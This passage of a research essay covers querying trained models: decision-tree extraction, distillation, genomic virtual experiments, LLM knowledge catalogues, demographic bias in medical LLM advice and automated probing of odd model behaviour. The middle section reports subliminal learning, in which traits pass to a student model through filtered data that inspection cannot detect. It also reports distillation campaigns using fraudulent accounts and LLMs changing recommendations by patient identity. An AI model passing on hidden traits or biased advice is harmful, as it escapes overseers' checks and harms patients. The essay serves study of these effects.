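| A standard statistical search of the training data | 28% | 30% |
| Random pairs of findings | 6% | 12% |

The statistical search produced a shorter list of its strongest candidates, so the last column gives the fairer comparison. There, the search did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, and its list included nearly all the relationships that survived from GPT-6 Astra's. These figures illustrate Sullivan's link uncertainty, since the descriptions of the models were very accurate but most of the surprising things in the models were noise.

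### Readable students and opaque ones

A questioner can also use a model's answers to train a student model, which may or may not be readable. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996) presents TREPAN, a method that produces a readable student. The student is a decision tree that imitates a neural network, built using the network's answers as labels.

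Ordinary tree-building runs short of data, because every test splits the examples into smaller groups. After five or six tests, only a handful of patients may be left on a branch. TREPAN solves this by inventing more patients who fit the branch and asking the network about them. To decide which branch to extend next, it scores each one by

$$\text{share of cases that reach it} \times (1 - \text{fidelity})$$

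where fidelity is how often the tree agrees with the network on that branch. Suppose 20% of patients reach one branch and the tree agrees with the network on 90% of them. The score is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. A branch with 5% of patients and 50% agreement scores 0.025, so TREPAN would extend that one first.

TREPAN's tests can be conditions such as "at least two of chest pain, sweating and pallor", which can replace several yes/no tests in a row. A person can also limit the size of the tree, which makes it easier to read but lowers its fidelity. Even an accurate tree can mean nothing to an expert, as Quinlan's chess tree showed. TREPAN also draws each finding for its invented patients separately, so some patients may have impossible combinations of findings.

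Distillation uses the same kind of answers to train another opaque model. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe it as a common way to make smaller or cheaper models. If the teacher gives each possible answer $k$ a probability $p_k$ and the student gives it $q_k$, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

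$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. A triage teacher that returned "immediate" with 55% probability and "urgent" with 45% would be telling the student that the case was borderline, which a single label would hide. When only the teacher's text is available, the student learns to reproduce the text.

The student may become as skilled as its teacher, but it also stores the skill in weights, so a nurse who couldn't understand the triage model wouldn't understand a distilled copy either.

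### What a student learns that a reader can't see

A student can also pick up traits that nobody can find in the teacher's answers. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, which *Nature* published the following year. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as the owl, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They removed any reply that contained anything other than numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student often came to prefer the same animal.

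In an experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the original model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of replies, compared with 91.1% after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured cats. A student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher named the cat in 2.9% of replies, so training on numbers alone did not cause the change.

Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no visible difference between numbers from a teacher model that preferred pandas and ordinary ones. A simple classifier scored 0.53 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is chance. The effect varied a great deal. It was generally stronger for politicians than for animals, and weaker when the teacher produced chess moves instead of numbers. One of their three models, Ministral, showed almost no effect.

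Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to expect something like this when teacher and student start from the same model. Suppose the student has weights $w$ and the teacher has $w + d$, where $d$ is a small change that produces the trait. Let $J$ record how much each output on the number task changes when each weight changes. The two models' outputs then differ by about $Jd$. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J d$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. To see whether this step points towards the teacher, we multiply it by $d$:

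$$d^\top(\eta J^\top J d) = \eta\,\lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result is never negative, so the step can't point away from the teacher's weights, even though the task has nothing to do with pandas. The argument doesn't guarantee that the student will start naming pandas, and it applies only indirectly to a teacher that was given an instruction without any change to its weights.

It does help explain why the two models usually have to be related. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that when two unrelated open models, Qwen and OLMo, each learned from the other's numbers, preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found only weak transfer between different base models. Other experiments have reported stronger transfer between unrelated models,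 but in those the teacher wrote ordinary prose, and people and AI models can often find traces of the preference in the text.

Researchers also disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. Many experiments use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's "rank" limits how many different directions of change it can make. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the opening instructions. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of replies with the same instructions as in training and in 12.9% without them.

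Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison but tuned the size of the training steps separately for each rank. The peak in the middle disappeared, and the effect grew stronger as the rank fell. With the same 25,800 lists of numbers, a student named cats 3% of the time when they trained all its weights and 87% of the time at rank 1. Penalising large changes to the weights restored the effect at high ranks, and training all the weights produced it when there was vastly more data. Their explanation, that the effect grows when training can make only limited changes, is therefore more convincing than the claim that LoRA itself is responsible. In both studies, though, training all the weights on an ordinary amount of data usually didn't produce the effect.

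### Copying a skill at industrial scale

Companies have strong reasons to distil a competitor's model. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, to improve their own models. That is about fifty times as many exchanges as there were judgements in the five decades of research that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed. In September, Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba.

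Anthropic is an interested party, but US security agencies have made similar accusations. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name six Chinese companies and conclude that distillation made the companies' development faster and cheaper.

A person reading one exchange a minute, without a break, would take about 30 years to read 16 million. A student model can learn from them without anyone reading them, so queries can transfer a skill between models without anyone coming to understand it.

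## Virtual experiments on scientific models

Biologists who query a trained model do want to understand something, namely the cells that supplied its training data.

Most of this work is in genomics. DNA is a long string made up of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T, and some stretches, called genes, carry instructions for making proteins. A cell first copies a gene into RNA, and the amount of RNA it makes is called the gene's expression. Expression depends on the promoter, a stretch of DNA around the point where copying starts, and on enhancers, which can raise expression from many thousands of letters away. Proteins called transcription factors bind to short patterns of letters, called motifs, in promoters and enhancers.

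More than 98% of the genetic variation observed in people lies outside the parts of the genome that code for proteins, and nobody could test all of it in the laboratory. Sequence-to-function models take a stretch of DNA and predict what laboratory instruments would measure. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that takes a million letters of DNA, predicts 5,930 kinds of measurement for human cells, and can assess a mutation in under a second. *Interpreting Cis-Regulatory Interactions from Large-Scale Deep Neural Networks for Genomics* (Toneyan and Koo, 2023) argues that a network fitted to an experiment's results can stand in for the experiment, so researchers can "measure" any sequence they like.

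### Changing one letter at a time

The basic virtual experiment is in silico mutagenesis, which means making mutations in a computer:

1. Run the model on the original sequence $x$ and record its prediction $f(x)$.
2. Replace the first letter with each of the other three in turn, and run the model each time.
3. Restore the first letter and do the same at every other position.
4. Score each position by the largest change it produced.

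As *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* defines it, the score for position $i$ is the largest change over the alternative letters $b$:

$$s_i = \max_{b \neq x_i} \left| f(x_{i \to b}) - f(x) \right|$$

A sequence of 1,000 letters needs 3,001 queries. The researcher then looks for runs of high-scoring letters and compares them with known motifs.

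In *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters*, Karollus, Mauermeier and Gagneur (2023) used the method to explain a puzzling laboratory result. Earlier experimenters had moved a motif called the TATA box along a promoter and measured expression at each position. Expression dropped sharply when the box was about 50 letters before the start of the gene. Either the TATA box works badly there, or inserting it destroys something else.

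Enformer, a Google model from 2021, predicted the same drop. Karollus and colleagues then slid a block of eight blank letters along the promoter instead, and it too had little effect except around that position. In silico mutagenesis showed that the prediction depended most on the letters ATTGG, which read CCAAT on the other strand of the DNA. CCAAT is a common promoter motif known as the CAT box, and the inserted TATA box had probably overwritten it. This is a good hypothesis that a laboratory could test by moving the CAT box, but Karollus and colleagues did not.

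The scores need to be computed and checked with care. Gjoni and Pollard (2024), in *SuPreMo*, warn that shifting a mutation's position within the input window can change a model's prediction. Karollus and colleagues therefore averaged six predictions for each sequence, using both strands and small shifts. Koido, Tomizuka and Terao (2024), in *Fundamentals for predicting transcriptional regulations from DNA sequence patterns*, consider it essential to compare the predicted effects of mutations with measured ones, because a model can predict well from ordinary DNA and still be wrong about the effects of mutations.

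Changing one part of an input at a time also misses parts that can compensate for each other, just as ticking one box at a time missed the fever rule. Toneyan and Koo's toolkit, CREME, scrambles DNA in tiles of 5,000 letters. It finds the tile whose scrambling lowers Enformer's predicted expression most, leaves that tile scrambled, and searches for the next. They ran it on 152 sequences in which the surrounding DNA boosted a gene. In 59 of them, the enhancers could compensate for each other, so scrambling any one had little effect. In 28, the enhancers depended on each other, and in the other 65 their effects roughly added up. On average, five tiles accounted for more than 80% of the gene's predicted activity.

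### Libraries of designed sequences

Researchers can also change many letters at once and fit a surrogate to the results. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, do this with a method called SQUID. They make 100,000 variants of a sequence, giving each letter a 10% chance of mutating, and record the model's prediction for every variant. The surrogate adds up an effect $\theta$ for each letter and passes the total through a curve $g$:

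$$\phi = \sum_i \theta_{i,x_i} \qquad\qquad \hat{y} = g(\phi)$$

The curve is included because mutations after the first often have little further effect. For example, the transcription factor AP-1 binds to TGAGTCA. One bad mutation can be enough to prevent binding, and a second then does no further harm, but a plain weighted sum would subtract the damage twice. For one sequence containing this motif, $R^2$ against the model's predictions was 0.58 with a plain sum and 0.86 with the curve.

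Seitz and colleagues also compared the scores with laboratory measurements of mutations at 15 places in the genome linked to disease. With Enformer, the average correlation with the measured effects was 0.450 for in silico mutagenesis and 0.480 for SQUID. The gains were slightly larger with two other models. The surrogate matched the measurements better than the predictions it was fitted to, much as Goldberg's equations were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The reason is probably similar too, since fitting one simple formula to 100,000 predictions averages out the model's erratic responses to particular sequences.

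In *PoolParty*, Liu, Cordero and Kinney (2026) present software for designing such libraries and try it on SpliceAI, a model of splicing. In splicing, the cell cuts unneeded stretches called introns out of the RNA copy of a gene and joins the remaining pieces, called exons. A short pattern, the 5′ splice site, marks where an exon ends and an intron begins. A similar pattern nearby can act as a decoy. Liu and colleagues asked how a decoy's position and strength affect use of the genuine site at the end of exon 7 in the gene SMN2.

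They generated 2,000 decoys of nine letters each, 20 at each of 100 levels of strength, and inserted every decoy at 100 positions around the genuine site. Each of the resulting 200,000 sequences had a control with one letter of the decoy changed to disable it. The two sequences form a counterfactual pair, so the difference between them comes from having a working decoy and not from disturbing the DNA at that spot. If SpliceAI gives the genuine site probability $p_d$ with the decoy and $p_c$ with the control, the effect is

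$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_d}{1-p_d} - \ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$$

A fall from 0.9 to 0.5, for example, gives −2.2. Liu and colleagues averaged the 20 effects for each combination of position and strength and fitted a surrogate with three smooth terms:

$$\Delta \approx \beta_0 + s_1(\text{position}) + s_2(\text{strength}) + s_3(\text{position}, \text{strength})$$

$R^2$ on combinations left out of the fitting was 0.82 for decoys in the exon and 0.71 for decoys in the intron. Stronger decoys suppressed the genuine site more. Decoys in the exon suppressed it more than those in the intron, and suppression peaked when the decoy was about 20 letters before the genuine site.

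A biologist can remember that and apply it to a new mutation, which no one could do with 200,000 pairs of predictions. But the scores are for averages over 20 decoys, so the surrogate would be less accurate for any single decoy. The left-out combinations also alternated with the fitted ones, like the squares of a chessboard, which makes them easier to predict than decoys in a different gene would be. Real DNA provides some support. Decoys are unusually scarce on the exon side of genuine splice sites, as we would expect if decoys there do harm and evolution has removed them.

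### Taking a hypothesis to the laboratory

*Base-resolution models of transcription-factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (2021), by Žiga Avsec, Melanie Weilert and colleagues, combines queries to a model with edits to the DNA of living cells. The team trained a network, BPNet, to predict where four transcription factors bind in mouse stem cells. Queries suggested that one of the factors, Nanog, tends to bind patterns that repeat about every 10.5 DNA letters, which is one full turn of the helix, so the repeats all face the same way. They also suggested that a nearby motif for another factor, Sox2, helps Nanog bind, but that Nanog's motif does little for Sox2.

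The researchers then used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to break individual motifs. As the model had predicted, breaking a Sox2 motif reduced Nanog's binding nearby, while breaking a Nanog motif had little effect on Sox2. Seitz and colleagues later found the 10.5-letter rhythm again by applying SQUID to BPNet, which is further evidence about the model but not about the cells.

*CRISPRi screening in cultured human astrocytes uncovers distal enhancers* gives a success rate for a model's predictions, but not for mechanisms found by varying the model's inputs. The researchers tested 979 possible enhancers in astrocytes, a type of brain cell, and used the results to train a random forest to predict which enhancers control which genes. They then picked five predicted links to genes involved in Alzheimer's disease and other neurodegeneration, and switched off each enhancer in the laboratory. The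 experiments confirmed four of the five links. This fits the model's estimated precision of 0.8, but with only five tests the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99%.

In some apparent confirmations, the laboratory finding came before the model's prediction. AlphaGenome predicts that a small insertion found in some leukaemia patients raises the expression of TAL1, a cancer gene 7,500 DNA letters away. In silico mutagenesis suggests that the insertion creates a binding site for the protein MYB. Laboratory researchers had already worked out this mechanism, so recovering it is a useful check on AlphaGenome but doesn't show how often the model's new suggestions will be right.

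### Images made for a neuron

Neuroscientists can record from a brain, experiment on a model of it, and test the results in the same animal within days. Walker, Sinz and colleagues, in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice that were looking at natural images. They trained a network to predict the responses, then adjusted the pixels of an image step by step to raise the predicted response of a chosen neuron. Many of the optimized images were more complex than the blurry patch of stripes that textbooks describe as the stimulus that most excites such neurons. When the researchers showed the optimized images to the same mice, the chosen neurons responded more strongly than they did to control images.

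In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019), Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo did something similar in monkey V4, a later stage of visual processing. Their images raised activity at the chosen sites above the levels that natural images produce. They also tried to excite some sites while keeping others quiet, with good but imperfect results.

Testing the images in the animal is especially important here because searching for the image with the highest predicted response also favours images whose response the model overestimates. An image that exploits a flaw in the model can have the same predicted response as one that strongly activates the neuron.

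The experiments also leave much of the mechanism unexplained. A researcher can know which image activates a neuron most strongly without knowing how the retina and cortex turn that image into a response.

### What the models got wrong

Karollus and colleagues tested Enformer by simulating published laboratory experiments with it. It did well on promoters. In one experiment that combined a thousand promoters with a thousand enhancers, its estimates of promoter strength correlated with the measured values at 0.81, but its estimates of enhancer strength correlated at only 0.14.

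| | Laboratory | Enformer |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in expression explained by the promoter alone | 54% | 90% |
| Median change in expression when a confirmed enhancer is disabled | about 20% | about 4% |

The first row comes from small loops of DNA, which Enformer was never trained on. The second row is stronger evidence because it covers 522 confirmed enhancers in their natural positions. Enformer still tended to predict larger effects for real enhancers than for false candidates, so it could help rank candidates even though it got the sizes of the effects wrong.

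The neglect was worst at long range. Enformer takes in about 196,000 letters of DNA, but the outer two-thirds added only about 1% to the variation in expression it could explain, even though about a quarter of the confirmed enhancers within its range lie there. Karollus and colleagues suggest that the cause is a shortage of clear examples. Stretches of DNA that resemble enhancers are equally common at every distance, but most confirmed enhancers are close to their genes. Real enhancers are therefore rare among the lookalikes far from a gene, and a model can do well in training by ignoring nearly all of them.

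Toneyan and Koo's virtual experiments on Enformer found that most of the enhancers it recognised were close to their genes, and that moving an enhancer closer increased its effect in much the same way for different genes. This pattern is partly true of real cells. *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function* found that enhancers in human immune cells also weaken with distance, and *Modeling nascent transcription from chromatin landscape and structure with CLASTER* argues that most regulation is local. But Enformer exaggerates the decline, and a biologist who had only the model to question could mistake its pattern for a law of gene regulation. Measurements in cells were needed to show that the model's typical predicted effect was about five times too small.

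Newer models have reduced the problem but not solved it. AlphaGenome's input of a million letters covers 465 of 471 confirmed pairs of enhancer and gene. It is better than Borzoi, an earlier model, at matching enhancers to genes more than 10,000 letters away, but Avsec and colleagues report that both still underestimate very distant enhancers. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for genomic models, left out long-range enhancers because most of the models it covers accept fewer than 6,000 letters, too few for the task.

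Models have difficulty with cell types as well as range. *BEND 2.0* (2026) tested whether models could choose enhancers that would be active in some types of cell and inactive in others. AlphaGenome scored −0.222 and Enformer −0.228. Choosing by a laboratory measurement and scoring on a repeat of that measurement gave +0.673. Using AlphaGenome's internal activity instead of its predictions improved its score to −0.096, so the model holds some relevant information that its outputs don't show.

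Models also struggle to predict what happens when one regulator changes. *Context-aware sequence-to-function model of human gene regulation* (Aksu and Vingron, 2026) introduces Corgi, which takes a stretch of DNA and the expression levels of 2,891 regulators, mostly proteins that control genes, so it can make predictions for cell types that were not in its training data. For new genes in new cell types, its predicted expression had an average correlation of 0.86 with the measured values. It also relied on regulators that make biological sense, such as well-known stem-cell factors in stem cells.

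Aksu and Vingron could not get accurate predictions by lowering one regulator in Corgi's input, because the output hardly changed. They suggest that a change in one of nearly 3,000 numbers gets diluted, and that the model leaves out the changes in other regulators that would soon follow in a real cell. Corgi had also learned from natural cell types, which differ in many regulators at once, so it had little opportunity to learn what each does alone. Similarly, a triage model can't separate the effects of pallor and sweating if its patients always have both.

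Aksu and Vingron found a way to check the model Corgi without laboratory experiments. They simulated the loss of a transcription factor in two ways, either by lowering its level or by scrambling its binding sites in the DNA. If Corgi had learned how the factor works, both changes should have similar effects. Across 320 combinations of factor and sample, the correlations between the two predicted effects on RNA were mostly between 0 and 0.3. Such poor agreement is a warning sign, but even good agreement would have shown only that the model was consistent with itself.

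Training on real interventions may help. Ota (2026), in *Central Dogma Transformer II*, trained a model on cells in which experimenters had switched off particular genes or enhancers. Ota reports an average correlation of 0.84 between predicted and measured effects for genes left out of training, though there were only five such genes.

### Checking the answers

Genomics is well suited to virtual experiments because its inputs come in natural parts and a laboratory can make nearly the same change to a real cell that the researcher made in the computer. DNA also avoids some of the nonsense that random forms produce, since any short string of its letters is a molecule that somebody could build. But Toneyan and Koo warn that scrambled DNA may be so unlike the training data that the model's predictions become unreliable. They advise staying close to natural sequences and treating the results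 as hypotheses.

The other advantage is that cells can supply the evidence that Sullivan says is needed to link a model to the world, though researchers often don't collect it. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, show how much can go wrong without it. They applied five explanation methods, including in silico mutagenesis, to three genomic models that predict where transcription factors bind, and compared the highest-scoring DNA letters with binding sites known from experiments. The methods usually found at least half of the binding site for a factor with a long, distinctive motif, but almost always missed the site for two others, SP1 and TBP.

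SP1 binds in stretches rich in G and C, and TBP in stretches rich in A and T, so the models may have been responding to the general mix of letters rather than the site itself. In that case an explanation could describe the model correctly and still mislead a biologist. The methods also disagreed with each other, with no two having a correlation above 0.4 when averaged over the models and factors. Yet individual sequences where the top scores fell exactly on the known site were easy to find, and a paper that printed only those would look convincing.

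Zhou and colleagues used a language model to survey 3,575 genomics papers from 2010 to 2025 that drew explanations from learned models. Most reported one to three successful examples, and 86% used only one explanation method. Nearly half judged the explanations by eye. Only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, tested them in a laboratory.

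## Language models questioned by the million

No single laboratory can check a language model's answers the way a biologist can check a genomic model by measuring the cell, because people ask language models about everything from film directors to chest pain. But querying them costs little, and researchers have used millions of queries to catalogue the statements a model produces, to measure how its medical advice shifts when one detail about a patient changes, and to trace odd mistakes to particular words.

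### A catalogue of statements

Most tests of a language model's knowledge use questions that somebody wrote in advance, so they can't turn up anything the writer didn't think to ask about. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used each answer to generate the next questions. They began with a single name, Vannevar Bush, who in 1945 wrote about linking documents together. The result was GPTKB, a knowledge base (a database of short statements) drawn from one of OpenAI's GPT models.

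1. They asked the model for everything it knew about Bush, as statements with three parts, such as "Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT".
2. The model sorted the last parts into names of particular things, such as MIT, and everything else, such as dates and descriptions.
3. They asked about every new name in the same way, then about the names in those answers, and so on to a depth of ten steps.
4. A program merged relations that differed only in wording, such as "isA" and "instanceOf", and removed some duplicate people.

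MIT came up one step from Bush, Alan Turing two steps away and Kyoto three. The project asked GPT-4o-mini about 5.8 million names, and the resulting catalogue held 101 million statements about 2.9 million of them. It took 27 hours and cost $3,500, including trial runs. It was fast because OpenAI could process up to a hundred batches of 10,000 names at once.

Once the statements are in a database, a single search can replace thousands of queries. One search shows that the catalogue lists 119,000 people as American but only 7,000 as Indian and 3,000 as Chinese. Another finds 318,000 statements that one person is married to another, but only 8,000 of them also appear in reverse. Someone who knows that Ann is married to Bob can infer that Bob is married to Ann. The method may account for some of the missing statements, since a reply lists only some of what the model could say about a person.

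To check accuracy, Hu and colleagues searched the web for 1,000 of the statements and had another language model judge whether the results supported them. The judge found that the results supported 31% and contradicted 7%. It rated 61% as plausible, meaning they could be true or false. The questioned model invented some entries, and it could keep producing fictional characters by changing a number, as with "Agent 71" and "Agent 72".

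*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with GPT-4.1, a stronger model. Both catalogues identified things mainly by their names, so facts about the city of Munich and the film *Munich* could end up in one entry. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) fixed this by attaching a short description to every entry and including it when asking for facts. The model also compared each new mention with the most similar existing entries. The process took 47.7 million calls to OpenAI's models. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports the new catalogue's accuracy.

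| | First version | Version 1.5 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini |
| Statements | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Things described | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Judged true (automatic check) | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| Judged false (automatic check) | 7% | 19.5% | 0.5% |

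The accuracy figures are only roughly comparable because the checks changed along with the models. In the latest check, the judge saw a description of each subject, and the share judged true fell to 80% when the description was removed. People who checked 200 statements from version 2.0 judged 94.5% of them true.

A rerun might still produce a different catalogue. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, built small catalogues on ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40, an index of German shares. They built each one ten times with GPT-4.1-mini, starting from the same name and with random choice turned off. The size was fairly stable, at about 1,670 names for Babylon with a standard deviation of 200. The contents varied much more. To compare the names in two runs, $A$ and $B$, they divided the number in both by the number in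 either:

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The average score was 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for the sitcom and 0.51 for the shares. If two runs have $n$ names each and share $s$ of them, a score of $s/(2n - s) = 1/3$ gives $s = n/2$, so half of each run's names appear in the other. Many of the remaining names differ only in phrasing, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk". When Giordano and Razniewski also counted names with nearly the same meaning, 58% to 69% of names had a match.

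Starting from a different name or turning randomness on barely changed the results, but changing the language of the questions changed them a lot. The Turkish run on Babylon found 412 names, while the Italian run had reached 11,759 when the researchers stopped it after four days, having produced ever longer variants of names it already had.

Giordano and Razniewski's remedy is to keep only the names that appear in all three runs of a group. When they compared the names kept from one group with those kept from another, the share with a match rose from 58% to 75%. This removes flukes, but it would keep any error that the model makes every time. They did not measure the accuracy of their catalogues.

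### One case, many patients

To find out what the model does with a patient, somebody has to give it patient cases. A triage nurse could read every medical statement in a catalogue of facts and still not know how the model would handle one.

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* that April. Researchers at the New York medical school gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Within each case, only the description of the patient changed, for example to Black, homeless or high-income.

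An earlier, smaller version, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), shows how much the effects differed between decisions. It used 500 cases, each presented once with no description and once with each of 23 descriptions. Nine models answered four questions about all 24 versions of each case, giving 432,000 answers (500 × 24 × 9 × 4).

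| Decision | Models with a significant difference | Example, compared with the same cases without a description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the case urgent? | 2 of 9 | Score 2.7% higher for Black patients (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Which further tests? | 4 of 9 | Score 7.4% higher for high-income patients (Qwen 2 72B) |
| Send home, observe or admit? | 7 of 9 | Score 13.6% higher for homeless patients (Phi 3.5 mini) |
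| Is a mental health assessment needed? | 9 of 9 | Score 73.3% higher for homeless patients (GPT-4o) |

Across all nine models combined, the effects on triage were tiny. Describing the patient as Black, homeless, Native American or transgender raised the urgency score by 0.015 to 0.018 on a 0-to-1 scale, a net change of fewer than two answers in a hundred.

In the full study too, the effects on mental health recommendations were much larger. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review, reports that the models recommended assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as for other groups. TechTarget instead reports that they did so six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. That would be more worrying, since it compares the models' recommendations with medical need. The review adds that the main patterns held for all nine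 models after a statistical correction for the large number of comparisons.

This design gives good evidence about causes. Each case appears with and without a description, and the two versions form a counterfactual pair, so Holland's problem doesn't arise. If the average difference between the versions across all cases is larger than chance would produce, adding the description caused it.

It is less clear which aspect of the description mattered. The control version has no description, so adding one also lengthens the text and suggests that somebody thought the patient's identity worth mentioning. Comparing the high-income and low-income versions avoids this problem because both contain a description. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients, so the effect of income doesn't depend on the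 control.

The design also cannot show by itself that a difference is a mistake. A doctor might reasonably admit a homeless patient whom she would otherwise send home to rest, but ordering a scan because a patient is rich is much harder to defend. This is another case of Sullivan's link uncertainty, and only medical evidence can resolve it.

Descriptions can also interact. Being poor might matter more for an uninsured patient, and a study that adds one description at a time would miss this, just as ticking one box at a time missed the fever rule. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese language models, combined two options each for sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, giving $2^5 = 32$ versions of each of its 19 cases. The researchers ran every version 25 times to separate the effect of a description from the models' random variation.

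Results like these go out of date quickly, and a newer model isn't always better. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 cases with 32 descriptions. It recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases for several LGBTQIA+ descriptions, compared with 41% to 73% for similar groups with GPT-4o. Yet in *FairMedQA* (2025), a test of medical exam-style questions, GPT-5 was the least biased model, with an accuracy gap of 3 percentage points between groups of patients, compared with more than 19 for the worst model. These findings are compatible because *FairMedQA* measures how often a model answers correctly for each group, while Omar and colleagues measure how often its recommendation changes, including on questions such as screening, where a cautious model can recommend screening for everyone in a group.

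A nurse can use such findings without understanding how the model works. If a record mentions that a patient is gay and the model suggests a psychiatric assessment for a sprained wrist, she has a specific reason to doubt the suggestion, and she can delete the word and ask again. Instructing the model to avoid bias is less reliable. According to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, such an instruction reduced the bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases.

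### From an odd answer to its cause

Omar's team knew in advance which details they wanted to vary. But when a model does something strange, the prompt may contain hundreds of words and no obvious cause. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE, a four-step system that automatically finds strange behaviour and searches for its cause.

1. Sample: run the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 replies to each.
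2. Screen: have an investigator model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, read the replies and flag anything unexpected. It also writes a yes/no question that detects the behaviour in a single reply.
3. Investigate: have the investigator edit the prompt, collect 30 fresh replies and see how often the behaviour still occurs. It does this for 5 to 15 different edits, and a separate model answers the yes/no question for every reply.
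4. Verify: have a judge, again an AI model, score how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to explain a short animation program. One function in the program multiplies a random fraction by a parameter called `max`, rounds down and adds a second parameter called `min`. With `max` set to 10 and `min` set to 2, the rounded number is between 0 and 9, so the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 replies.

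The investigator changed only the parameter names, to `a` and `b`, and the error then appeared in 1 of 30 replies. It came back with the names `upper` and `lower` and became rare with `multiplier` and `offset`. The investigator concluded that Gemma had relied on what the names suggested instead of working through the arithmetic.

Chance can't explain a fall from 26 to 1. If an edit has no effect, the difference between the rates in two sets of 30 replies has a standard error of at most

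$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.13$$

or 13 percentage points, and this difference was 83 points. When Karvonen and colleagues use the experiments to test other methods, they count an edit as effective only if it moved the rate by at least 50 points, and as ineffective only if it moved it by 15 or less. The price is that the system misses rare behaviour. It doesn't investigate anything that occurs in fewer than 30% of replies.

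A programmer can use the explanation of Gemma's error to predict that other misleading names will cause trouble, and replace them before asking. Some other cases are just as easy to apply. One model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the user had written "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the line became "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

An investigation costs about $1 to $2, not counting the cost of running the model under study. Karvonen and colleagues ran 28,330 of the cheaper kind for about $26,000. Most of the value seems to come from the experiments rather than the ideas. The researchers took four odd behaviours whose causes others had already published, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time.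 Plausible guesses are therefore easy to produce, and the edits are needed to tell them apart.

Even so, Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the explanations are probably partly wrong or leave out something important. They treat the measured effect of each edit as fact and the explanation only as a summary. The renaming experiment shows that the names matter in this program, but not that Gemma ignores arithmetic whenever a name is suggestive. The explanation also doesn't describe the calculation inside the network.

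The researchers also had to discard many results before they could use the experiments as a test. Some explanations were too vague, and some edits changed more than one thing. About one edit in ten did not have the same effect when another AI agent carried it out in its own words. Stronger models also yielded fewer behaviours with a concrete cause, so the method may be less useful for the models that people most want to understand.

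### Looking inside, or asking the model itself

Karvonen and colleagues used the experiments to find out whether tools that read a model's internal activity help to explain it. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. In some runs it could also use one of three tools:

- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity
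- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes that activity in a few sentences
- a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity into a list of labelled features

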